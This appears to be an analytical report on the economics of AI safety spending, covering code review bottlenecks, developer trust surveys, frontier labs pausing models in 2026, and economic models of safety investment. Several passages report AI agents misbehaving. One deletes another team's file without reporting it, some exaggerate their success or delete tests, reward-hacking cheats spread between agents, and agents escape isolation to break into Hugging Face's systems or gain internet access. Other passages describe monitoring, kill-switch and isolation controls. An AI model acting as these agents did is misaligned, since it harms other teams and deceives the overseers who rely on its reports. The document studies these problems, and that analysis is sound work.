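Counting reversals misses many problems in code. Engineers usually reverse a change because it has caused obvious trouble, and they may fix a smaller fault with another change instead. Undiscovered security holes don't lead to reversals, and neither does working code that nobody at the company understands. Faults may also go unnoticed for longer when fewer people read the code.

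The number of reversals can also grow even when their share of changes is stable. He and colleagues estimated that by April 2026 AI use had raised each developer's reversals 1.4-fold and total pull requests 1.8-fold. A developer who had previously made 100 changes, 2 of them reversals, would now make 180, 2.8 of them reversals. The share would fall from 2 to about 1.6 percent, but there would be more failures to clean up. Bug fixes grew 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests in general. The researchers could not tell whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones in AI-written code.

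This was one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools, and human review has held up better elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organizations. People reviewed about 80 percent of changes that showed no sign of AI use, about the same share as in early 2024. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors differently, so a few prolific contributors may explain it. The rate fell below 30 percent for people who ran fleets of agents, though their work was already reviewed less often than other people's in early 2024, when only about half of their changes received a review.

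In many cases AI helps a human reviewer instead of replacing one. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 39 to 46 percent of the developers surveyed used AI to draft review comments with a person involved, while 13 to 23 percent let it write them autonomously. Its interviews suggest that developers adopted AI review because the number of pull requests was growing. We would expect this if companies pay for assurance when a lack of it slows them down.

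### Whether review has become the bottleneck

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The paper measured coding activity by commits, which are saved sets of edits. Tools that complete a line of code raised commits by 40 percent. The total gain was 140 percent with interactive agents and 180 percent with autonomous agents. But MIT Sloan reports that developers produced only 50 percent more projects and 30 percent more releases.

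Review can't explain all of this loss, because much of it came earlier. LeadDev, a site for engineering managers, reports that in the same study autonomous agents increased lines of code by 741 percent, pull requests by 65 percent and releases by 20 percent. The 20 and 30 percent figures for releases may be different estimates from the paper. The drop from 180 percent more commits to 65 percent more pull requests happened before a colleague could formally review anything. Developers may have spent time checking the agents' work themselves, or the agents may have saved their edits more often and written longer code than necessary.

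Demirer and colleagues blame human bottlenecks in general. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. The harmonic mean in the first section corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5, and a strict minimum to zero. If AI effort A and human effort H both start at 1 and matter equally, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

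Output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

In an example with invented equal weights for AI and human effort, doubling AI effort raises output by 21 percent, and multiplying it by ten raises output by 26 percent. Any further increase in AI effort would add less than one percentage point. But if human effort then doubled, output would reach about 2.5 times its original level. This illustrates why an hour of human work can become much more valuable after AI makes code easy to produce.

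Human effort includes deciding what to build, combining changes and preparing a release, so the estimate doesn't measure review alone. The evidence for a review bottleneck is stronger at the company He and colleagues studied. AI-written changes there took about 20 percent longer than comparable changes to go from first human review to merging. The company kept output growing mainly by letting changes bypass human reviewers, and late in the study it began approving some automatically. The bottleneck in safety checks led to more automated checking, but it also led the company to accept less human scrutiny.

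User demand may be another limit, because faster code review would not help a company if nobody wants the extra software. Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps in four large app marketplaces but no increase in total app use.

### Rising use and falling trust

The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* reports that the share of developers who trusted the accuracy of AI tools fell from 43 percent in 2024 to 33 percent in 2025. Over the same year, the share who used these tools or planned to use them rose from 76 to 84 percent.

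It is tempting to conclude that trust then recovered. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) announced that over 87 percent of respondents had some trust in AI's output. But the survey had new answers to choose from:

| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when the output is easy to verify | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it only for low-risk tasks | 16.3% |
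| Do not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |

A developer who uses AI but checks everything might have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025 and the first answer in 2026 without changing their mind. The 87 percent combines every answer containing the words "I trust it". The respondents are also volunteers, not a random sample, as Our World in Data points out, so changes in who responds could shift the results from year to year.

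People can sensibly use a tool they don't trust if checking its work is quick. Suppose a task takes a developer an hour by hand, checking the AI's version takes 15 minutes, and 40 percent of the time the AI fails and the developer has to do the task by hand anyway. Using the AI then takes an average of 15 + 0.4 × 60 = 39 minutes, which saves 21 minutes. If checking took 40 minutes, the average would be 64 minutes and the tool would waste time. Distrust therefore holds back adoption less in programming than it would in law or medicine, where checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it.

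Some developers also have little choice about using AI. He and colleagues note that Shopify, which sells software for running online shops, made effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of employees, and that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. But even willing users don't use AI for some work. Only 20 percent of developers who build with AI use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot software that customers use, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026).

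### How often agents cheat

A passing test is less reassuring if the agent cheated. On December 1, 2026, the safety company Gray Swan launched a public record of its tests of AI models, including one that measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. In an example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

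Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which a model cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among 20 models, this rate ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Cheating also happens in real work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously exaggerated their success in around 2 percent of them. One agent said it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one of them. The 2 percent rate isn't comparable with Gray Swan's because it covers different models and only severe cases.

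Automated review may not stop cheating from spreading once agents work in teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round. Seeing a teammate's cheat made others copy it, and 34 percent of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw. A company would therefore have to catch cheats and also keep other agents from seeing them.

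A company can spend less on checking an agent's work if the agent cheats less often. Suppose a review costs $50 and always catches a cheat, and a missed cheat costs the company $2,000. Review is then worth paying for if the agent cheats on more than 2.5 percent of tasks. At Gray Swan's rates, the expected loss from an unreviewed task would be $160 with Gemini 4 Neon and $16 with GPT-6.2 Astra, so the company would review only Gemini 4 Neon's work.

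That would be reasonable if the company bore the whole loss. If each missed cheat also cost the public $10,000, the total expected loss with GPT-6.2 Astra would be $96, so review would be worth its cost to society but still not to the company. Safer models can therefore lead companies to spend less on checks that the public would want to keep.

Buyers have a good reason to compare cheating rates, but it is unclear whether many do. Gray Swan's results are too recent to have influenced most purchases. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, developers used Anthropic's and OpenAI's models about equally and Google's much less, which matches the order in Gray Swan's test. But the survey came out two months before Gray Swan's results, and developers may prefer Anthropic's and OpenAI's models because they are more capable. Developers can also notice bad work without a published score. In Stack Overflow's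 *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 66 percent complained of AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite".

If buyers did choose based on these figures, developers would have a commercial reason to work on at least one problem, cheating, that also concerns catastrophic-risk researchers. Gray Swan classifies cheating under loss of control, which it counts as a catastrophic risk.

### What companies pay for checking

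The clearest spending figures are for AI that writes code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or from roughly $1.60 to $19 per pull request. The figures leave out reviewers' time, and the researchers give no separate cost for automated review.

By a rough calculation, the company would have needed about nine more human reviews per developer each month to raise the share of changes reviewed by a human from 68 percent back to 89 percent. If a review takes half an hour and an engineer's time costs $100 an hour, the extra reviews would have cost about $465 per developer each month, more than half of what the company spent on Claude Code. The company was willing to pay for unlimited AI tools but evidently not for the extra reviews, although it may also have had trouble finding enough experienced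 reviewers.

Spending on monitoring is also hard to see because, according to the 2025 survey, developers who build or use agents mostly watch them with tools they already had. Among those who answered a question about monitoring and security, 43 percent used Grafana and Prometheus, a common pair of general monitoring programs. Only 5 percent used Protect AI, the start-up that Palo Alto Networks bought that year. A company can extend its existing monitoring to agents at little extra cost, and the work would probably never appear in an AI safety budget.

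## Frontier models held back over safety in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic held back models because of their own doubts about safety, sometimes when customers were eager to buy them. If safety spending follows bottlenecks, these doubts should have sharply increased that spending, since a developer that can't trust its best model can't sell its most valuable product. But a developer can also use such a model itself, without having to satisfy any customer.

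### From Mythos to the November warnings

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. The company gave access only to selected organizations, mainly so they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. Many other customers would presumably have paid for the model, so weak demand wasn't the obstacle.

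In July, OpenAI agents taking part in an internal cybersecurity evaluation got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI had not planned to release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). The same month, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described failures that appeared when staff tried a model built for long tasks, and that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused staff access to the model, then restored some of it after adding tests and monitoring.

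On August 7, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model rated "High" needs safeguards before deployment, while a "Critical" one also needs them during development, even if no release is planned. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned training run remained on hold.

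This was an early test of the if-then commitments described in the first section, and OpenAI accepted a delay. But it was also responding to the break-in, so it might have accepted the delay even without the framework.

By September 11, Astra was on sale. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that customers were using it so heavily that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Astra's bottleneck had apparently moved from safety to compute in about five weeks.

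On September 20, OpenAI's monitoring detected that an agent in training had gained limited internet access. OpenAI later said it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from that day until October 1. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) placed the decision on September 25, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. If the pause began on September 20, it can't have been a reaction to the publicity five days later.

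*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on November 24, reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely. The article relies on more than two dozen anonymous sources familiar with the debates and does not say how many employees held these views, but Anthropic confirmed that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

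### What OpenAI says it changed

On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* brought together the safeguards that the company had adopted or strengthened since the break-in:

- Frontier models train without live internet access. OpenAI had announced this in October, according to Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.
- A central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop the job. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that output also stops if the system itself fails.
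- Researchers should document the evidence that a training run is safe before continuing it. OpenAI wants these documents to become full safety cases.
- A model and its safeguards must pass a review before employees use the model in their ordinary work, and another before its public release.

The protections change as more people use the model:

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
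| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees, in their ordinary work | Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers and the public | Alignment, automatic filters and later investigation |

The second stage is risky because the model can access the internet, employees' messages, OpenAI's source code and the systems that run the company. OpenAI has to rely more on alignment at this stage, although it acknowledges that alignment alone can't yet prevent harm during research.

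The 35-second limit begins only when someone decides to stop a job, so Control Room can shorten the shutdown but not the time people take to decide on it. In September, monitoring detected the agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. It is unclear how much of that time people spent deciding.

Safety cases are also less settled than the other changes. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, calls them an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

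OpenAI can choose to loosen most of these requirements. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, applies to released models and only in some cases to internal ones. Reviewers from METR and Redwood Research found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, and the company has since extended that monitoring.

### How much money, staff and compute moved

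A list of rules doesn't show how much a company spends on safety, because a new rule may cost almost nothing or stop a billion-dollar project. *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had "shifted resources towards safety" (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" but published no budget.

The best figure is OpenAI's August estimate that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the compute needed to run the models it monitored. At that rate, a fixed supply of chips can do about a sixth less work when the models are monitored. The company told reporters that it would not pass the cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. It did not disclose what share of its compute it monitored. Monitoring would add 2 percent to total compute if that share was a tenth, and 10 percent if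 it was half. The 20 percent estimate is unrelated to the 20 percent that OpenAI promised for superintelligence research in 2023.

OpenAI also moved its safety and alignment research to the new secure environments first, while many other projects waited. Safety researchers therefore had priority, but they didn't necessarily get more compute. As with Cruise's budget, safety's share could have risen only because other work stopped.

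Evidence about staff is even weaker. Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI board's safety committee, described several teams that together employed about 200 people, according to techyes.pages.dev's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. Without an earlier count, this doesn't show whether OpenAI added anyone.

The evidence for new rules is therefore much stronger than the evidence for new spending. Still, monitoring is a continuing expense, and customers didn't ask for most of it. This spending goes toward keeping AI systems under human control, which is closer to catastrophic-risk research than most of what companies bought in the earlier cases.

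The losses from the pauses themselves are harder to estimate. Compute was scarce when the second pause began, and chips that aren't training a model can often serve customers instead. OpenAI may therefore have given up less than it would have if chips had been plentiful, although there is no evidence that the shortage influenced its decision.

### Amodei's argument for slowing down together

In mid-September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that spending more on safety was no longer enough (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". He thought AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that commercial competition could make the dangers worse.

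Suppose researchers need six months to learn how to control a new model, and their company trains a stronger one every three months. By the time they understand one model, its successor is three months old. A larger budget solves this only if it makes the research faster, and some experiments take time however many people work on them.

Amodei wanted rules for the whole industry. A simple example with two developers shows why one of them might refuse to slow down alone. Suppose a month's delay saves a developer $1 billion by preventing accidents that would hurt its own business. If it delays alone, it loses $2 billion in sales to its rival. If both delay, each loses only $0.3 billion in sales. The table gives one developer's gain or loss, in billions of dollars:

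| | Rival delays | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Developer delays | +0.7 | −1 |
| Developer releases | +2 | 0 |

Each developer does better by releasing, whatever its rival does, so both release and gain nothing. If both had delayed, each would have gained $0.7 billion. A binding rule would make both richer, before counting any benefit to the public.

The result depends on the invented figures. If accidents were expensive enough, a developer would delay even without an agreement. OpenAI paused alone twice, for a total of about 25 days, and Astra sold very well after the first pause. OpenAI nevertheless says that its pause hurt it competitively (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). This suggests that a leading developer can stop alone for a few weeks without serious harm to its business, but nobody has tried it for a year.

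Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei about the commercial race but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown that kept every company in its current place would benefit the leader most, which is a good reason for someone else to set the terms but doesn't make a slowdown a bad idea.

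Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably to Amodei's essay. Altman had already discussed a coordinated pause at a staff meeting, and on November 30 he and Greg Brockman called for limits on how far AI may surpass people, with the limits open to change as safety methods improve. Reece (2026), a programmer, compares the two proposals in *Today's AI safety posts* and observes that Amodei worries more about how fast AI advances, while OpenAI's leaders worry more about how far it gets ahead of humans.

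### Leave or stay

Some employees had already concluded that the companies would not be careful enough. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, though he judged current models to be low-risk. Both evidently considered the danger serious, but they disagreed about whether to keep working at Anthropic.

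David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) reported that he called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. The September pause supports that reply, but a pause after an incident is weak evidence of how a company behaves when nothing has visibly gone wrong.

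On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, published an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). How such departures affect safety spending depends on how firmly a company holds to its own requirements. If it can't release a model without a convincing safety review, departures make qualified reviewers scarce, and the company has to pay more for them. If executives can lower the standard, the company may release the model with fewer people to object. Employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

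Paul Christiano, the former OpenAI researcher whose defense of human-feedback training appears earlier, made the opposite choice in September, joining the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI to serve on its safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. He thought he could help if OpenAI "rises to the occasion" and urged outsiders to judge the company by behavior they can verify.

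Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". The delayed training run is some evidence for this, but the company has not published what the delay cost.

### Using a model without selling it

An unreleased model can still be very valuable to its developer. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

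If Claude's 26 percent share came on top of what the human researchers would have done anyway, Anthropic would get about 1.35 times as much research (1/0.74) from the same staff. A rough value for Claude's share is 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development spending, or about $420 million a month in the first half of 2026. Both figures are probably too high because supervision takes time, Claude may lead the easier projects, and much of the money pays for chips. Claude models that customers could also buy may have done some of the work.

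Internal use is likely to become more valuable. Christiano noted OpenAI's prediction that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, though his own forecast ranged from several months to several years. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years.

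Internal use is the most important exception to the idea that customers' worries make developers invest in safety, because the developer gets much of a model's value before anyone outside the company has to trust it. A bank that buys an AI agent can refuse to pay without tests and certificates, but no outside buyer can do this when Anthropic uses its own model.

Keeping a model inside the company also doesn't contain the danger, as Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills and the break-in at Hugging Face had already shown. Christiano went further in an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), arguing that people might have very little chance of controlling a system even if its developer had trained it entirely inside a data center.

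On November 30, Amodei announced a small limit on Anthropic's internal use of its models. The company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making future models more capable. As worded, the pledge still allows the new model to do safety research during those two weeks. The wait is a first step toward a speed limit on AI that improves AI, one of the principles for legislation that Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists it with four others: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside the companies, and pacing the frontier.

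The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the 14-day wait far too short in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that AI systems need six more generations to improve themselves to a much higher level, so the waits would add 84 days in total. The 60-day minimum that Amodei discusses elsewhere in his essay would add 360 days. Amodei admits that 14 days is short but argues that it stops a new model from improving its successor immediately and gives people some time to study it. The pledge is still unusual because it restricts a use that earns Anthropic no direct revenue and that no customer would see.

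### Whether a barred release makes safety worth more

Being able to use a new model internally reduces what a developer would pay to make it safe enough to sell, at least while chips are scarce. Suppose a developer can use a group of chips to earn $60 million a month by serving customers with an old model, or $100 million with a new one. If safety doubts prevent the new model's release, resolving them is worth $40 million a month. Now suppose the developer could instead use those chips to run the new model for its own research, worth $80 million a month. It would do that until it could release the model, so resolving the doubts would add only $20 million a month. If the research were worth more than $100 million a month, the developer would keep the model to itself even if it were perfectly safe.

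With enough chips, the developer could do the research and serve customers, and the incentive would return to $40 million. A developer with large expenses also can't cover them through research alone. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from recent model versions, so holding back several in a row would quickly hurt it financially.

A developer also has to believe that the safety problem can be solved. If a release would add $40 million a month for a year, or $480 million, the developer should pay up to $240 million for research with a 50 percent chance of success, but no more than $24 million if the chance is 5 percent. Barring a release therefore gives developers a strong incentive to fund safety research when the remaining problem looks manageable, but a weak one when nobody knows how to control the model, which is when the public most needs the research. Mills's sources disagreed about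 which situation they were in.

Developers could also sell what a model produces without giving customers the model. Mills reports that some people favor keeping the most powerful systems inside the companies and selling products based on them in fields such as science and mathematics. A drug company buying a molecule would test it but would have little reason to ask whether the AI system that designed it was under control, so even paying customers might give developers little incentive for safety.

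Internal use gives developers a reason to pay for one kind of safety: isolating and monitoring their models. After the break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and then had to approve the blocked projects one by one. Safety was the bottleneck in OpenAI's own research until isolation and monitoring let the work resume. Outside pressure added to this incentive. Lawmakers were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill by August 10, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). California later sued OpenAI.

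This incentive is strongest for failures that interrupt the work, such as an agent breaking into another company, which causes an investigation and weeks of delay. A developer interested only in faster research would have little reason to check whether an agent that does excellent research is hiding aims of its own, because the hidden aims cause no delay.

OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on October 1 and kept tightening its requirements in October and November. If the interruption alone had motivated the company, its interest in new safeguards would probably fade once training resumed. Two months is too short to tell, especially because doubts about stronger models were still delaying their release.

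## What happens to safety spending when deployment gets easier

Nobody can yet observe what OpenAI and Anthropic will spend on safety once the doubts about their strongest AI models are gone, but economic models offer some predictions. Much depends on why deployment got easier, because resistance to a company's product can fall without the product becoming safer.

### Four ways friction can disappear

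Suppose a hospital won't let an AI agent update patients' records. It could change its mind for four different reasons:

- The risk falls. A new version of the agent makes far fewer mistakes.
- Trust outruns the evidence. The staff have watched the agent work well for a few months and stop worrying, although nobody has tested it on rare cases.
- Checking becomes cheap. Software can compare every update with the doctor's notes for a few cents.
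- A rule disappears. The regulator no longer requires a doctor to approve each update.

If the risk has fallen, the hospital can sensibly spend less on safety per update. It still needs some monitoring, because the next version of the agent might be worse.

If the hospital trusts the agent more than the evidence supports, it also spends less on safety, but the agent makes as many mistakes as before. The saving lasts until a mistake becomes public, when spending probably jumps. OpenAI's release of the flattering version of GPT-4o followed this pattern.

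If checking were cheap, the hospital would probably check more updates, and it might still pay less in total. Whether patients benefit depends on how good the software is.

Ending a rule lowers a hospital's safety spending only if the rule had forced the hospital to do more than it wanted. A hospital that fears lawsuits might keep asking doctors to approve the riskiest updates even after the rule ends.

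All four changes can shrink a safety budget, so a smaller budget doesn't show whether AI has become more dangerous.

### One provider and its competing clients

Tsoy models an industry in which several competing companies, such as the travel agencies in the first section, buy access to the same AI model. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each client. Each client can then add its own safety training before the clients compete for customers.

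Accidents cost clients money through fines or a damaged reputation. In the basic version, the provider doesn't bear these costs directly. It still has a reason to invest in safety, because clients will pay a higher fee for a model that causes fewer accidents.

The cost to a client of producing one unit of output is

c = a + b/n^β

where

- c is the total cost per unit, including accidents;
- a is the cost that would remain even with a perfectly trained model;
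- b is the accident cost that training can reduce;
- n is the amount of safety training, counted in useful examples;
- β measures how quickly more training reduces accidents.

Suppose a is $5, b is $4 and β is ½. A unit costs $9 with one training example, $7 with 4, $6 with 16 and $5.50 with 64. Each fourfold increase in training examples halves the remaining accident cost, so each further dollar saved takes more examples than the last. Tsoy chose this formula because the errors of AI models tend to shrink in a similar way as training data grows.

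Clients generally invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's combined profit. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. The agency counts those customers as a gain, but for the industry they only move from one company to another. With five clients, moderately similar products and β = 1, Tsoy's formulas put each client's total safety training about 53 percent above the level that is best for the industry's profits. With two clients the excess is about 15 percent. (Both figures set the similarity of the products at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.)

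The provider may invest too little because it must share the benefits with its clients. Suppose it negotiates half of the gains, and 10,000 of its general examples help each client as much as 100 of the client's own. If clients pay by subscription and also do some training themselves, the provider does only a quarter of the safety training that would be best for the industry. The clients make up the difference, so the final products are just as safe, but each client pays to repeat work that the provider could have done once for everyone.

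This model gives some reason for optimism about easier deployment. In a larger market, each client has more accidents to prevent and so invests more in safety. Lower running costs have the same effect because companies use more AI. If cost became the bottleneck for AI agents in 2026, as some of the surveys suggest, cheaper agents could therefore raise safety spending.

But more use can also do harm. When Tsoy includes harm to consumers in the calculation, the best level of safety training can fall as well as rise. A safer model is cheaper to use, so companies use it more, and the accidents that training can't prevent become more common.

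These results assume that clients bear accident costs and that AI can lower their other costs only modestly. If one client could use AI to drive its rivals out of business, the approximations behind the results would fail. The results also assume that the accidents are ordinary ones that more training data can reduce. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, so the finding that clients invest generously in safety doesn't apply to those risks.

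### Why spending can grow more slowly than use

In the first section's bottleneck example, safety work paid for itself by opening up new uses of AI. A firm that can already deploy AI wherever it likes has only its losses from accidents to worry about. The following is a simplified example with one firm and β = 1. The firm chooses its safety effort, n, to make this total as small as possible:

bQ/n + kn

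Q is the number of times the firm uses AI in a year, b is the accident cost per use that the firm would bear with one unit of safety effort, and k is the price of a unit of effort. The first term is the firm's loss from accidents, and the second is its safety spending. The total is smallest when another unit of effort saves exactly what it costs:

bQ/n² = k, so n = √(bQ/k)

Suppose the firm uses AI 10,000 times a year and a unit of effort costs $100. With one unit of effort, each use has a 10 percent chance of causing an accident that costs the firm $1,000, so b is $100. The firm should buy 100 units of effort, which lowers the chance of an accident to 0.1 percent. The table shows what happens when use grows fourfold, alone or together with one other change.

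| Situation | Uses | Safety effort | Safety spending | Spending per use | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 10,000 | 100 | $10,000 | $1.00 | 10 |
| Fourfold use | 40,000 | 200 | $20,000 | $0.50 | 20 |
| Fourfold use, accidents a quarter as likely | 40,000 | 100 | $10,000 | $0.25 | 10 |
| Fourfold use, firm pays a quarter of each loss | 40,000 | 100 | $10,000 | $0.25 | 40 |
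| Fourfold use, effort at a quarter of the price | 40,000 | 400 | $10,000 | $0.25 | 10 |

When use quadruples, the firm doubles its total safety effort, so effort per use halves. If b also falls to a quarter of its original value, total effort stays at its original level and effort per use falls to a quarter. But b can fall either because accidents have become less likely or because the firm bears less of their cost, perhaps because trusting customers no longer leave after an accident. The firm chooses the same effort in both cases, but there are four times as many accidents when only its share of the cost has fallen as when accidents have become less likely.

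The firm's accounts look the same in the last three rows, so an outsider who saw only the $10,000 couldn't tell whether the AI had become safer, the firm had escaped most of the cost, or checks had become cheaper.

If a law in the same example requires at least 150 units of effort in the starting position, the firm spends $15,000 and has about 7 accidents a year. Repeal would save the firm $5,000 and raise accidents to 10 a year. If the law requires only 80 units, repeal changes nothing, because the firm already does more. If the law had also kept use at 10,000, repeal could quadruple use, which would raise safety spending to $20,000 and accidents to 20 a year. Deregulation can therefore increase total safety spending while making the public less safe.

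The square root comes from setting β to 1. With β = ½, a fourfold increase in use would raise effort about 2.5-fold, which is still less than the growth in use. The example also assumes that the same safety work protects every use. If a robotaxi company has to learn the streets of each new city, its safety spending may keep up with its growth much more closely.

### When finishing first matters most

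Some developers may care less about selling a product than about being the first to build very powerful AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race. Each team has a given capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

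If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, each one chooses

s = μ/(eN)

or full safety if this comes to 1 or more. N is the number of teams. The letter e stands for enmity, which is 0 if a team doesn't mind losing to another and 1 if losing would be as bad as a disaster. The possible range of capability is μ. When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by cutting safety.

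With μ and e both at 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. If the two teams were only half as hostile, they would choose full safety. Surprisingly, at the original level of hostility, the chance of disaster with two teams rises to 67 percent if they know their own capabilities, or everyone's. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up, and a leader that knows its rival is close cuts safety to stay ahead.

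The model doesn't include customers, but they could matter. If buyers reject any AI that hasn't passed long tests, a team can't get far ahead by skipping the tests, which resembles a high μ. If buyers stopped caring and μ fell from 2 to 1, two hostile teams would go from full safety to half. Easier deployment would then do much more damage than it does in Tsoy's model.

This prediction assumes that the winner takes everything. OpenAI's experience in 2026 doesn't fit that assumption well, since Astra sold well after a two-week pause. The assumption may be more realistic for AI that improves itself, where a short lead could grow into a long one. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that a disaster is equally bad for every team, so even the most reckless developer has something to lose.

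### When checking costs more than the work

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect human checking to become the bottleneck for the whole economy. They argue that the cost of having AI do a task falls quickly as computing improves, but the cost of verifying the result falls slowly because it depends on people's time and experience. They think chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code spread first because a person can judge the output in seconds.

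Suppose AI does a task for $10 and a person checks the result for $5. A company that skips the check cuts the cost of the task by a third. If the AI's price falls to $1 and the check still costs $5, skipping the check cuts the cost by five-sixths, so the company and its competitors are all more tempted to skip it.

A company can profit from AI work that nobody has checked if skipping the check mainly endangers other people. Catalini and colleagues call this a "Trojan Horse" externality. Long, complex tasks are especially worrying because they may be cheap to automate but almost impossible for a person to check. Catalini and colleagues also expect companies to hire fewer junior workers, which would leave fewer experts able to check AI's work later.

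Companies could use AI to check AI, but systems trained in similar ways may overlook the same mistakes. In the last row of the table above, cheap checks kept the number of accidents at 10. If a shared blind spot made half of those checks worthless, there would be 20 accidents, though the firm would still record 400 units of effort.

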